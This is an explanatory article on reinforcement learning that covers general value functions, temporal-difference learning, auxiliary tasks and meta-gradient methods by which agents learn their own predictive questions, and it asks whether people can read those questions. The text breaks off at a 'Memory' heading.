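# Predictive questions that reinforcement learning agents discover for themselves, and whether people can read them

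## What is a predictive question, and how does an agent learn the answer?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by trial and error. Whatever the agent acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a row of sensor readings, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, called the reward, that scores what just happened. In a board game the reward might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and in a race it might be −1 for every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed so far, and the agent tries to find a policy that produces a lot of reward over the long run.

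An action that earns no reward now may lead to more reward later, so an agent that considered only the next reward would often choose badly. Many agents therefore learn a value function, which takes the current state (the agent's situation, or its best summary of that situation) and returns the total reward to expect from then on under a given policy.

A value function can be computed for any signal, not only reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) treats reward as one of many signals an agent could track, such as whether a loud bang just occurred or whether a tree is visible in the image. An agent can learn to predict these too, which can help it earn reward on the main task people judge it by. Engineers long wrote these predictive questions by hand, choosing which signals to predict, how far ahead to look and what behaviour to assume. With meta-gradient methods, the agent adjusts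 its own questions until answering them improves its performance, and it is then no longer obvious that a person can tell what it is predicting.

### The general value function

The usual way of writing such predictions down comes from Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, who called them general value functions, or GVFs. In current notation a GVF satisfies

v(s) = E[c′ + γ′ v(s′)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the state one step later, and c′ and γ′ are the cumulant and discount on the step between them. E is the average over what might happen if the agent follows the chosen policy. So the value of a state is, on average, the next cumulant plus the value of the next state multiplied by the discount. Applying the equation to itself repeatedly gives a sum of the next cumulant, the one after it times the first discount, the one after that times the first two discounts, and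 so on.

The cumulant is the signal whose future sum the agent predicts. It can be any number the agent can compute from its own stream of data, such as a bump sensor's reading, the current in a motor, or another prediction. If the cumulant is the reward, the GVF is an ordinary value function.

The discount is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far ahead the prediction looks. Sutton and colleagues interpret it as a chance of stopping. A discount of 0.9 is like a 10% chance at each step that the sum ends, which gives the prediction a horizon of about ten steps. The discount can also depend on the state. Setting it to 0 when some event occurs ends the prediction there, but the agent carries on. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a runner's spouse, who may not care when the race finishes but does care when the runner gets home for dinner. A prediction about that day could stop at either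 event.

The policy is the way of behaving that the prediction assumes, which may differ from what the agent is currently doing. For example, a robot driving straight ahead can predict what would happen if it turned left.

The cumulant, discount and policy together make up the question, and the agent's learned estimate of the resulting value is the answer. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, similarly distinguish question parameters, which determine what a prediction is about, from answer parameters, such as the size of each learning step, which determine how the agent learns it. The distinction matters because a question has a correct answer whether or not the agent has found it. For example, an agent may estimate the time to the next collision badly, but that doesn't change what it is estimating.

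### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot drives forward at a steady speed towards a wall. The cumulant is 1 on the step when the robot hits the wall and 0 on every other step. The discount is 0.9 until impact and 0 at impact, which ends the prediction there. The policy is to keep driving forward.

One step before impact, the value is 1, because the next cumulant is 1 and nothing follows it. Two steps before, the next cumulant is 0 and the robot moves to a state whose value is 1, so the value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Three steps before, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In words, the question is "if the robot keeps driving forward, how soon will it hit a wall?" The answer is on a scale where 1 means on the next step and numbers near 0 mean a long time from now or never.

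Changing only the cumulant changes the question. If the cumulant is 1 on every step up to and including the impact, the value three steps out becomes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, a count of the remaining steps that gives later ones less weight. If it is the current drawn by the motors, the question is how much charge the drive to the wall will use, with later steps again given less weight. In both cases, the wall only determines where the sum stops.

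With the original cumulant and a discount of 0.99, the value three steps from a wall is 0.98, hardly different from 1, and the value a hundred steps away is still about 0.37. With a discount of 0.9, the value at a hundred steps would be about 0.00003, too small for any learner to distinguish from no wall at all. If the discount is exactly 1 until impact, timing no longer matters and the value is the probability of ever hitting a wall. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) has a similar example, in which a simulated taxi predicts its chance of hitting a wall under a given policy.

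Changing only the policy can change the answer just as much, even when the robot's current position, sensors and time scale stay the same. If the question assumes that the robot will turn left and then drive forward, and the turn takes one step and leaves it one step from a side wall, the value is 0.9. If the question assumes that the robot will reverse, and the room behind it is large, the value is close to 0.

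In this example, a value of 0.81 could mean certain impact in three steps, a 90% chance of impact in two steps and otherwise no impact, or an 81% chance of impact on the next step. The expectation combines likelihood and timing into one number. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in predicting how machines will break down. With a discount below 1, its score for a type of failure need not equal the probability of that failure. So a person who knows the question exactly may still not know what a particular answer means.

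### Learning from the next prediction

The robot does not know when it is three steps from the wall. It could use the Monte Carlo approach, which is to wait for the crash, work out what each earlier prediction should have been, and correct them all at once. This works, but the agent has to store everything until the crash, and it learns nothing from a drive that somebody stops early.

The alternative is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton (1988) set out and analysed as a general method of prediction in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. The agent compares each prediction with the one it makes a step later. In Sutton's example, a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday says 75%. Because Tuesday's forecast is based on more information, the forecaster can raise the estimate for days like Monday straight away,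 without waiting for Saturday.

For a GVF the update is

new v(s) = v(s) + α [c′ + γ′ v(s′) − v(s)]

where α is the step size, a small number that sets how far each correction goes. The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Say the robot's current estimate is 0.50. It drives one step without hitting anything, and its estimate in the new state is 0.80. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the error is 0.22. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the earlier state rises from 0.50 to 0.522. On the step that ends in the crash, the cumulant is 1 and the discount is 0, so the target is exactly 1 and no later estimate enters into it.

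Real information enters the estimates at that last step. If every estimate starts at 0 and the robot repeatedly drives at the wall, the first crash changes only the estimate for the state just before impact, from 0 to 0.1. On the second drive, the estimate for the state two steps out rises to 0.009, because the next state's estimate is no longer 0. The estimate for the state three steps out first changes on the third drive. With enough drives and suitable step sizes, the estimates settle at 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

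Learning from a guess can work better than learning from what actually happened, as Sutton illustrates with a board game. Suppose long experience shows that a certain position loses 90% of the time. A player reaches it from a new position and then happens to win. A method that trains only on outcomes would rate the new position as a winner, because the only game that included it was won. Temporal-difference learning would rate it as bad, because it led to a position that usually loses, and this is surely the better conclusion. However, the learning target is only as good as the estimate it contains, which may be poor early in training.

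Yan and colleagues recently used temporal-difference learning to predict the remaining useful life of machines from sensor records, many of which stop before the machine fails. Monte Carlo training can compute its target only from records that reach failure, whereas temporal-difference training can use any pair of consecutive readings. Temporal-difference training gave better predictions than Monte Carlo training of the same network on a simulation and on NASA's C-MAPSS benchmark of degradation records, especially when few records ran to failure.

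Nobody has to label anything for the agent to learn this way. The 1 comes from the bump sensor, and the rest of the target is the agent's own estimate from the next state, which it observes as time passes. Sutton noted in 1988 that the training examples come directly from ordinary sensory input. A person may still have written the question by deciding that the bump sensor was worth predicting, and temporal-difference learning doesn't change that decision.

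A small error also does not prove that the agent has learned to look ahead. Kearney and Pilarski trained two predictions of the elbow angle of a robotic arm under human control. Both predictions answered the same question, with a discount of 0.99, or roughly 2.5 seconds of movement, and differed only in the features the agent used to compute its estimate. One copied the current angle. The other rose and fell before the angle did, as a prediction should, but had the larger error.

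### Many questions at once

Horde, the architecture for which Sutton and colleagues introduced GVFs, consists of a large number of small learners, which they called demons. Each demon has its own question and learns its own answer, and all of them learn in parallel from the same stream of data. (The original version has a separate reward for the moment when a prediction terminates. The notation above needs no such extra piece, because the cumulant on the final step can do its work.)

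Researchers tested the approach on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot sturdy enough to drive into walls for hours. One demon predicted how many steps the robot would take to reach an obstacle if it drove forward. The cumulant was 1 on every step, and the discount was 1 until the reading from the front infrared proximity sensor passed a threshold, then dropped to 0. Each step lasted about 30 milliseconds, and the demon's only input was which of 26 ranges the sensor's reading fell into. Its predictions closely matched the true number of steps. Another demon predicted how long a wheel would take to stop spinning. The stopping time changed when the experimenters moved the robot from carpet to hanging in the air, and later to a wood floor, and the demon's predictions changed to match.

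In the obstacle experiment, the robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting, but the question was only about driving forward. Learning about one policy while following another is called off-policy learning, and without it a robot could learn only about whatever it happened to be doing. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) note this limit in their own earlier work, where a mobile robot learned thousands of accurate predictions in real time, but all about a single policy. In Horde, eight demons learned eight different ways of spinning the robot, each to maximise a different sensor's reading, from 100,000 steps of mostly random spinning. Learning one such skill by practising it directly took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight that way would have taken about 200,000.

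### What an agent does with an answer

Having learned an answer, an agent can use it in two quite different ways.

An agent can act on the answer to a predictive question. The wall robot could brake whenever its answer exceeds 0.8, or its policy could take the answer as an input alongside the camera image and learn how to use it. An answer used this way is a predictive input. Kearney and Pilarski point to controllers for bionic limbs and industrial laser welding that work this way, where engineers specify by hand both the predictions and how the controller should use them.

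An agent can also benefit from learning an answer it never uses. In a neural network agent, an encoder turns observations into an internal representation, and separate output layers use that representation to choose actions, estimate value and answer any other questions. When an answer is wrong, training adjusts the encoder as well as the output layer. To predict collisions well, the encoder has to represent walls, and the policy may need that same information to navigate. A question used only to improve the representation is called an auxiliary task. The policy never receives its answer, so an engineer could delete that output layer after training without changing the agent's actions.

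The encoder already learns from reward, but reward can be rare. Predictive questions help mainly because a cumulant can give the encoder something to learn from on every step. Even random questions can help. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work in which agents predicted random features of their observations. This improved the representation even when the experimenters prevented the main task from changing the encoder, so that the representation was learned entirely from the random questions.

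What people can learn about an agent by reading its questions depends on which of the two uses applies. If the policy takes "collision soon" as an input, the question helps explain why the robot braked. If "collision soon" was only an auxiliary task, the question shows what kind of influence shaped the encoder during training, and the reason for braking is somewhere in the representation the encoder learned.

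### Knowledge, and quantities with names

The predictive knowledge research programme represents what an agent knows as predictions about its own future experience. White's *Developing a Predictive Approach to Knowledge* accordingly describes knowing a lot as keeping up many predictions about many courses of action. Ring's *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) gives the example that knowing your keys are in your pocket is the same as predicting that you would find them if you put your hand in.

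Keys and pockets have names, but a GVF's ingredients don't need them. A quantity is nameable if a person can state it in ordinary terms and compute it from the environment. The time until the next collision is nameable. A GVF could instead have a cumulant equal to 0.4 times one infrared reading minus 1.3 times the brightness of a patch of the camera image, with a discount that drifts between 0.6 and 0.95 depending on the view. This is also a legitimate question, and the agent would learn its answer with the same update as before. A person could compute the quantity from the formula, but would probably struggle to state it in ordinary terms.

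People can misread a prediction even when it has a clear name. One of Ring's examples is a forecast of the number of steps to the nearest wall. Ring warns against reading it as the distance to the wall, because the forecast concerns only what the agent will sense if it behaves in a certain way. The Critterbot's "obstacle" was also just a sensor reading above a threshold. If a surface reflected little infrared light, the reading might cross that threshold late or never, and the demon's answer could then match its own data perfectly while the robot ran into the wall.

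## How were predictive questions chosen before agents learned to choose them?

The engineers who worked on the Critterbot chose to have it predict the time to an obstacle, but they could have chosen almost any other question. If a robot has 10 sensors and an engineer considers only 5 discounts and 4 policies, there are 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 possible questions. The answer to any of these can serve as the cumulant of a further question, which gives 200 × 5 × 4 = 4,000 more, and this can be repeated without end.

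Most of these questions wouldn't help the robot. Kearney (2023), in *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel*, describes two main problems for predictive knowledge, which are finding the questions that support good decisions and learning their answers. An agent can't avoid the first problem by learning the answer to every question. Each question takes memory and computation, and an auxiliary task can do harm by taking up part of a network that the main task could have used. Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues (2022), in *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test*, trained an agent to find the shortest path to a goal in a small grid of four rooms. Auxiliary tasks about reaching the hallways between rooms sped up learning, while those about reaching the corners hurt performance early on.

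### Questions written by hand

In the simplest approach, an engineer picks questions that seem likely to help. Two well-known examples come from *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, in which Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) added auxiliary tasks to a game-playing agent and named the result UNREAL.

In one of these tasks, reward prediction, the network receives three recent frames of the game and classifies the reward on the next step as positive, negative or zero. This is roughly a GVF with the reward as its cumulant and a discount of 0. Because rewards were rare in many of the games, Jaderberg and colleagues chose the training examples so that half came just before a nonzero reward. Training the value function on such a skewed sample could have distorted the agent's decisions, but in an auxiliary task the skew affects only the features the encoder learns.

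In the other task, pixel control, Jaderberg and colleagues divided the central 80 × 80 pixels of the agent's view into a 20 × 20 grid of cells, each 4 × 4 pixels. A cell's cumulant is the average absolute change since the previous frame across all the pixels and colour channels in the cell. The policy is the one that maximises the discounted sum of these changes. This gives 400 questions of the form "how much could the agent make this patch of the picture change?" The agent learns the answers off-policy, from stored experience of playing the game.

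A person can state the question in both tasks because a person wrote the cumulants as formulas over rewards and pixels. It is harder to explain why pixel control helps. Jaderberg and colleagues reason that changes in what the agent sees often correspond to important events. But they tested pixel control on Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game in which walls and floors may shimmer and pulse, so a patch of pixels can change a lot when nothing important has happened.

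It did help, at least by the standards of 2016. Across 13 Labyrinth levels, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, against 54% for the same agent without the additions. It also needed about a tenth of the experience to match that agent's best performance. (UNREAL included a third addition, which was to train the ordinary value function further on stored experience.)

Other reasonable-sounding tasks did worse. When Jaderberg and colleagues had the agent reconstruct its input image, it learned faster at first than an agent with no auxiliary task but finished with lower scores. They suspect reconstruction put too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects were rarely in view. Predicting the next change in the pixels worked better than reconstruction, and learning to control the changes worked best. The researchers could rank these tasks only by training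 agents on all of them.

They also tried a variant called feature control, in which the cumulants are the activations of hidden units in the agent's own network. This improved performance on the one level where they reported trying it. But what a hidden unit responds to depends on training, so a question like "how active could this unit become?" may have no meaning in ordinary terms, and people may not be able to read it even though a person designed it.

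### Growing questions from other questions

In *On-line Discovery of Temporal-Difference Networks* (2008), Makino and Takagi had an agent add new questions as it learned. They used an architecture from Sutton and Tanner's *Temporal-Difference Networks* (2005), in which predictions can be about other predictions. For example, one node might predict what the agent will observe next if it moves left. Another might predict the first node's prediction after the agent moves right, which amounts to predicting what the agent would observe if it went right and then left. In GVF terms, each node's cumulant is the next observation or another node's next prediction, its discount is 0, and its policy is a single action.

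In the main test, the agent could step left or right around a ring of eight positions. One position showed a 1 and the others showed a 0, so the agent usually could not tell its position from a single observation. If it could predict what it would see after various sequences of moves, it would in effect know where it was.

The network starts with one node per action, each predicting the next observation. The algorithm then expands a node, adding one new prediction about it for each action, if three conditions hold:

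- The agent has had enough experience with the node. The algorithm judges this partly by whether a running error has stopped falling.
- The node is not redundant. A separate set of weights tries to compute the node's value from the observation and older nodes, and if it succeeds, the algorithm leaves the node alone.
- The node's prediction error is larger than the error of its parent (the node it makes a prediction about) would lead one to expect, so there is something left to explain.

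With suitable settings, the network grew to 16 to 20 nodes and predicted the ring almost perfectly after roughly 460,000 to 600,000 steps. When Makino and Takagi set the threshold for unexplained error too high, the network stopped growing at 6 nodes and its predictions never became that accurate. When they dropped any one of the conditions, the network still learned, but with more nodes.

The algorithm can also fail to find questions that the agent needs. Makino and Takagi describe a world in which the agent observes only the action it took some steps earlier. If the agent acts at random and the delay is two steps or more, the answers to every short question look random, and the algorithm will probably never build the longer questions that would reveal the pattern. It also cannot remove a question after adding it, and Makino and Takagi designed it only for single-bit observations.

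A person can read every question in such a network, since each is a list of moves followed by an observation, although the long ones would be tedious. However, none of the three conditions involves reward, so the network grows where its predictions are poor, whether or not better predictions would help the agent. This hardly matters in a ring with eight positions, but a robot outdoors could keep adding questions about how leaves move.

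### Proposing questions at random and keeping the useful ones

Generate-and-test methods propose questions more or less at random, measure how much the agent relies on each, and replace the ones it relies on least.

In *A Baseline of Discovery for General Value Function Networks under Partial Observability*, Schlegel, White and White (2018) built candidate questions from a short list of options. The cumulant could be one bit of the observation, the opposite of that bit, the answer to another question, or random noise. The discount could be 0, a constant, or a number that changes when a chosen event ends the prediction. The policy was either to act at random or to repeat one action forever. One possible question is how likely a certain bit is to switch off if the agent keeps driving forward.

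Schlegel and colleagues tested the method in Compass World, a grid with coloured walls in which the agent sees only the colour directly ahead. The agent had to answer five fixed questions about which colour it would reach by driving forward, and it used its answers to the randomly generated questions as inputs to those five predictions. The researchers scored each generated question by the total size of the weights that the five predictions placed on its answer, and periodically replaced the lowest-scoring 10%. Over 100 million steps the five predictions kept improving, and the surviving questions supported them better than the initial random set had. In a separate check, the researchers started with 45 questions taken from an expert's design and 155 that predicted only noise, and the method removed the noise questions first.

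A question with a low score can still be useful, though. If the agent needs answer A to compute answer B, and the five fixed predictions use only B, then A can score near zero even though the agent depends on it. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They add that their generator may propose near-duplicates because it ignores the questions already in the network.

Their score requires something to use the answers, but nothing uses the answer to an auxiliary task. Rafiee and colleagues therefore scored the features that each auxiliary task had shaped. Normally every task adjusts every feature, which makes it hard to tell how much any one task contributed. They therefore divided the hidden layer's features among the tasks, so that each task trained only its own share but could use all of them. With eight auxiliary tasks, the main task trained only a ninth of the features.

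In Rafiee and colleagues' first version of the method, a feature's score is a running average of

Σₐ |wₐ f|

where f is the feature's current output, wₐ is the weight from that feature to the main task's value estimate for action a, and the sum is over all actions. If a feature's output is 0.5 and its weights to four actions are 0.2, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, its score at that moment is 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. An auxiliary task's score is the total for the features it trained.

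Every candidate question was how quickly the agent could reach a randomly chosen place. The cumulant was −1 on each step, the discount was 1 until the agent arrived and 0 on arrival, and the policy was to get there as fast as possible, so the answer was minus the number of steps needed.

Rafiee and colleagues tried this in the four-room grid, a larger maze and a pinball game, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. In the two grids the agent had eight auxiliary tasks, and every 1,000 steps the method replaced the two with the lowest scores. In pinball it had five and replaced one every 5,000 steps, sparing any task too new to judge. Averaged over 30 runs, agents learned faster with generate-and-test than with no auxiliary tasks or with a fixed random set in all three environments. (The abstract of the first version also claims an advantage over hand-designed tasks, which the abstract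 of the later version leaves out.)

In the grids, the places that survived were mostly close to the goal. This is not very surprising, because the main task also gave −1 per step until the agent reached the goal. A question about reaching a square next to the goal is nearly the same as the main task's value function, so it should produce features that the main task can use. In pinball, the surviving places were mostly in the central area, on the way to the goal. When Rafiee and colleagues trained new agents from scratch with a random selection of surviving tasks, those agents also learned faster than agents without auxiliary tasks.

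The method could find only questions about reaching places, because its generator produced no other kind. This kept the questions readable, but it also meant that a person had already made most of the choice. The score is also indirect, because a large weight shows that the main task's value estimate relies on a feature, but the agent might have learned just as quickly by relying on a similar one instead.

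### Accurate answers that don't help

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) argue in *What's a good prediction?* that a prediction's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness, though researchers judge predictions by accuracy more often than by usefulness.

The robotic arm predictions, where copying the current elbow angle gave the smaller error, already suggest that a more accurate estimator can be less useful. Kearney and colleagues give an artificial example with a discount of 0.3, in which the cumulant is a square pulse, a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back. Over the period shown, an estimator that repeats the signal's last value has a lower total error than one that anticipates each jump but gets the values somewhat wrong. With such a low discount, the correct answer (suitably scaled) differs noticeably from the current signal only within a few steps of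 each jump, so copying is nearly right most of the time. But it is wrong just before the jump, when a warning would be useful. If the pulse were a collision, this estimator would signal the collision only after it had happened.

Kearney and colleagues then looked at what happens when other predictions depend on a bad one. They put an agent in a square pen in the game Minecraft, 30 blocks on each side. The agent received 100 randomly chosen pixels from its camera image and a signal for whether it was touching something. Two learners predicted whether the agent would feel a wall if it reached out. One used a rich set of features computed from the agent's observations. The other had a single input that was always on, so its prediction was one number that could not depend on what the agent saw and could go up only after the agent touched a wall.

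The question was about behaviour the agent was not always following, so the researchers could not compare the predictions with what happened next. They instead used RUPEE, a running estimate of how much a learner could still reduce its error given its features. The single-input learner accumulated less of this error over 250,000 steps and 30 trials.

Kearney and colleagues next had agents predict what the touch prediction would be if they turned left or right, using the touch prediction's output as the cumulant. These predictions all had good features and differed only in which touch learner supplied the cumulant. Their RUPEE scores were similar, but the predictions themselves differed when averaged over 150 cases in which the agent approached a wall and turned left, leaving the wall on its right. The predictions built on the single-input learner indicated a wall on the right before the agent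 had turned, and a wall on the left even as it turned away. Those built on the other learner were more accurate.

The Minecraft result partly reflects how RUPEE scores learners. A learner with one input has very little room to improve, so it can get a low score while knowing almost nothing. The researchers could easily tell which turning predictions were better by comparing them with the true layout of the pen. But an agent in a more complicated world has no such layout to check, and has to rely on errors it can compute from its own experience. Both examples compare two answers to the same question, so they do not directly test how to choose between questions. Accuracy seems even less suitable for that, since a robot could predict with perfect accuracy that a light which is always on will stay on.

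Kearney and colleagues propose judging a prediction by the relevance of its features, which they measure as

|w| / α

where w is the weight on a feature and α is that weight's own step size. A separate algorithm adjusts each step size during learning, and it tends to shrink as the weight settles. A weight of 0.5 with a step size of 0.01 scores 50, and a weight of 0.05 with the same step size scores only 5. So the measure favours features that have large, stable weights. It separated the two touch learners, which step sizes alone had not done late in training. It also separated the turning predictions. Those built on the single-input learner never settled, and their step sizes stayed at about 0.25.

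This measure shows whether an agent has good grounds for its answer, but the agent could have good grounds for predicting something irrelevant to its main task. Kearney's later thesis concludes that agents should choose predictions by how useful they are for making decisions, not by accuracy alone.

The direct way to measure how much a question helps an agent is to train the agent with and without it and compare the rewards. Testing thousands of candidates this way would take thousands of training runs, and the failures wouldn't show how to improve the questions. But if a question's cumulant and discount are adjustable numbers rather than choices from a fixed list, researchers can calculate how a small change to each would affect the agent's later performance and adjust the question accordingly.

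## How can an agent learn which questions to ask?

An agent's learning rule contains numbers that engineers usually set by hand, such as the discount on future reward. A small change to one of these numbers changes the agent's updates, which changes the weights it ends up with and therefore how well it performs. If every step is a smooth function, calculus gives the derivative of later performance with respect to that number. This derivative is called a meta-gradient, and the numbers the agent adjusts with it are called meta-parameters.

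### Tuning the agent's own discount

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to two meta-parameters: the discount in the agent's ordinary value function and the bootstrapping parameter, λ, which sets how much a learning target relies on the agent's own later estimates. A λ of 0 gives the one-step temporal-difference target, and a λ of 1 gives the Monte Carlo target.

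The agent first updates its weights on one batch of experience, using the current meta-parameters. It then measures how well the new weights perform on the next batch, and moves the meta-parameters in the direction that would have improved the result. The chain rule gives that direction:

∂J′/∂η = ∂J′/∂θ′ × dθ′/dη

Here η stands for the meta-parameters, θ′ for the updated weights, and J′ for the measure of performance on the second batch. The first factor measures how performance changes with the weights, and the second measures how the weights change with the meta-parameters.

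The second batch matters because an update can look good on the experience that produced it just by fitting the noise. The discount used to measure performance also stays fixed, because otherwise the agent could change how it was scored, for example by lowering the discount to 0 so that only the next reward counted.

In a simple test, the agent predicted rewards along a chain of ten states. Half the states gave a reward of 0.1, and the other half gave random rewards that averaged zero. The agent could learn a separate discount for each state, and it learned high discounts where the reward was reliable and low ones where it was random. This cut the noise out of its learning targets. A person can easily read this result because each meta-parameter was the discount of one known state.

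Xu and colleagues also tried the method on 57 Atari video games, with a single discount and a single λ for all states. When episodes began from positions that human players had reached, learning both numbers raised the median score from about 212% to 293% of the human level. A value function learned under one discount is wrong under another, so the researchers gave the value function and policy the current discount and λ as extra inputs. When they learned only the discount, leaving out this input lowered the median from 268% to 183%, which was worse than not learning the discount at all. Learned questions raise the same problem, because a correct answer may become wrong when the question changes.

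The method works for any differentiable part of a learning rule. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) later had a neural network produce the agent's entire learning target. Learning questions changes less of the learning rule, because the agent still predicts discounted sums and learns its answers by temporal-difference learning.

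### Learning the questions for auxiliary tasks

In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) used meta-gradients to learn the questions themselves. Their agent has two networks.

The first network, with weights θ, receives the most recent observations. It contains the encoder and the output layers for the policy, the value estimate and the answers. It produces one answer per question, and most of the experiments used 128 questions.

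The second is the question network, whose weights η are the meta-parameters. It receives the few observations that follow each prediction and outputs a cumulant for each question. In the Atari experiments it also outputs a discount for each question, while in the simpler gridworlds the researchers set the discount by hand. The network's final step keeps every cumulant between about −1.57 and 1.57 and every discount between 0 and 1, but the network can otherwise combine the observations in any way.

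The question network can receive future observations because a cumulant, like a reward, arrives after the prediction. The agent waits a few steps until the observations are available, then computes the cumulants and uses them to train its answers. This delay doesn't slow the agent's behaviour, because the agent doesn't need the questions or the answers to choose an action.

The same separation appears in *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026), which reuses the algorithm to train an agent on historical share prices with learned cumulants and discounts. The question network receives a short stretch of future market data, which would make trading very easy if the policy received it too. But the policy receives only the current state of the market and the agent's holdings, so the trained agent can trade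 without knowing the future.

The third part of a question, the policy, is always the agent's current main-task policy, and the question network does not choose it. Every question therefore has the form "how much of this signal will follow if the agent carries on as it does now?", and no question can be about what would happen if the agent did something else. The correct answers also change as the agent's behaviour improves, even if η stays the same.

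Training consists of an inner loop and an outer loop. In each step of the inner loop, the agent collects new experience and makes the update

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − α ∇θ L_main(θₖ₋₁) − α ∇θ L_ans(θₖ₋₁, η)

∇θ means the derivatives with respect to every weight in θ, and α is the step size, so each update changes the weights slightly to reduce both losses. One part of the main-task loss, L_main, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the agent expected, and another corrects the value estimate. L_ans measures the squared error of the answers. The target for each answer is the discounted sum of the question's cumulants over a limited number of steps, plus the agent's discounted estimate of what comes after.

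The agent makes L of these updates while the questions stay fixed. L is the unroll length, and was 10 in most of the experiments. The outer loop then makes one update to the question network:

new η = η − β ∇η [L_main(θ₁) + L_main(θ₂) + … + L_main(θ_L)]

where β is the step size for the questions. The agent carries on from its latest weights, θ_L, with slightly different questions, and the process repeats.

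The main-task loss contains no cumulants or discounts, so the questions can affect it only through the encoder that the answers share with the policy and value estimate. A change in η changes a cumulant, which changes the target for an answer. The answer's error then adjusts the encoder differently, which changes the representation that the policy and value estimate use. If the answers had their own encoder, the meta-gradient would be zero and the questions would never change.

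The outer update keeps a question if learning to answer it changes the encoder in a way that lowers the main-task loss. The update has no term for whether the answers are accurate or whether a person could say what the questions are about.

That loss is a stand-in for performance, because the agent cannot differentiate an Atari score with respect to its weights. The agent instead uses the same loss that trains its policy and value estimate. A question might therefore lower the loss mainly by making value estimates more accurate, without immediately improving the agent's choices.

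Veeriah and colleagues tried two versions of the inner loop. In one, both the main task and the answers train the encoder, as is usual with auxiliary tasks. In the other, only the answers train it, which is a harder test of the questions because the policy must use a representation learned entirely from them. They also tried using only the last main-task loss in the outer update, instead of the sum. Both losses worked, but the sum was more stable, and it favours questions that help early in the unroll as well as at the end.

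### An example with one weight

Suppose the encoder is a single weight θ, which starts at 0. The question sets a target η for this weight, currently 1. The inner loss is ½(θ − η)² and the step size is 0.1, so each update moves θ a tenth of the remaining distance towards η. The main-task loss is ½(θ − 3)², which is lowest when θ is 3. As in the harder test, only the question trains the encoder. To keep the arithmetic short, the outer loop uses only the main-task loss after the last update.

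After one update, θ is 0.1. If η had been slightly higher, θ would have risen by a tenth as much, so dθ/dη is 0.1. The slope of the main-task loss at this point is 0.1 − 3 = −2.9. The meta-gradient is the product of the two:

−2.9 × 0.1 = −0.29

It is negative, which means that raising η would lower the main-task loss, so the outer loop raises the target.

After ten updates with the target at 1, θ is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.651. A small rise in η would now have raised θ by about 0.651 times as much, because it would have affected all ten updates. The slope of the main-task loss is 0.651 − 3 = −2.349, and the meta-gradient is

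−2.349 × 0.651 ≈ −1.53

This has the same sign as before but is about five times as large.

The best value of η also depends on the number of updates. The main-task loss is always lowest at θ = 3, but with fewer updates the agent needs a more distant target to get there, because a more distant target makes each update larger. After one update θ is 0.1η, so the best target is 30. After ten updates θ is about 0.651η, so the best target is about 4.61. With fifty updates, the best target is about 3.02.

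If the outer loop instead adds up the main-task loss after each of the ten updates, the best target is about 6.14. With that target, θ passes 3 between the sixth and seventh updates and ends at 4.0. The overshoot is worthwhile because θ gets close to 3 sooner.

Even when the main task stays the same, the best target also depends on the agent's step size, its current weights and the unroll length. With a step size of 0.5 and one update, the best target would be 6 instead of 30. With the original step size and θ starting at 2, it would be 12. Someone who read a target of 30 as a description of what the main task requires would be wrong by a factor of ten.

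In this example the exaggeration disappears once θ reaches 3, because the best target is then 3 for any unroll length. But a real agent's policy, experience and representation keep changing throughout training, so its questions at any moment may reflect what its encoder still has to learn as well as what matters in the environment.

### Looking one update ahead or many

A meta-gradient with an unroll length of one is myopic, because it counts only the immediate effect of a change in the meta-parameters. This takes much less computation than counting the effect over many updates.

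In the one-weight example, dθ/dη after each update is 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.1. It goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and reaches 0.651 after ten updates. The factor of 0.9 appears because each update keeps nine tenths of the old weight. In a network with a million weights, this factor becomes a table with a million rows and a million columns. Xu and colleagues (2018) replaced the table with a single number between 0 and 1. Setting that number to 0.9 would give the exact answer in the one-weight example. In their Atari experiments they set it to 0, which ignores all but the latest update. With that setting, the agent in the example would compute a meta-gradient of about −0.23 after ten updates, instead of −1.53.

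In this case the myopic value is too small but has the right sign, and Xu and colleagues found it good enough for tuning a discount. It is less suitable for learning questions because, according to Veeriah and colleagues' formula, a myopic meta-gradient favours cumulants that push the encoder, in a single step, in the direction the main task already would.

Suppose the encoder has a feature that roughly tracks a ball's position, but the policy puts almost no weight on it. A question that makes the feature more precise will hardly change the main-task loss after one update. Over ten updates, the policy may learn to use the feature, and the question can get credit for the improvement. In one gridworld where only the answers trained the encoder, Veeriah and colleagues found that unroll lengths of one and two updates did not produce a useful policy, though a length of 50 did worse than 25.

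#### Memory

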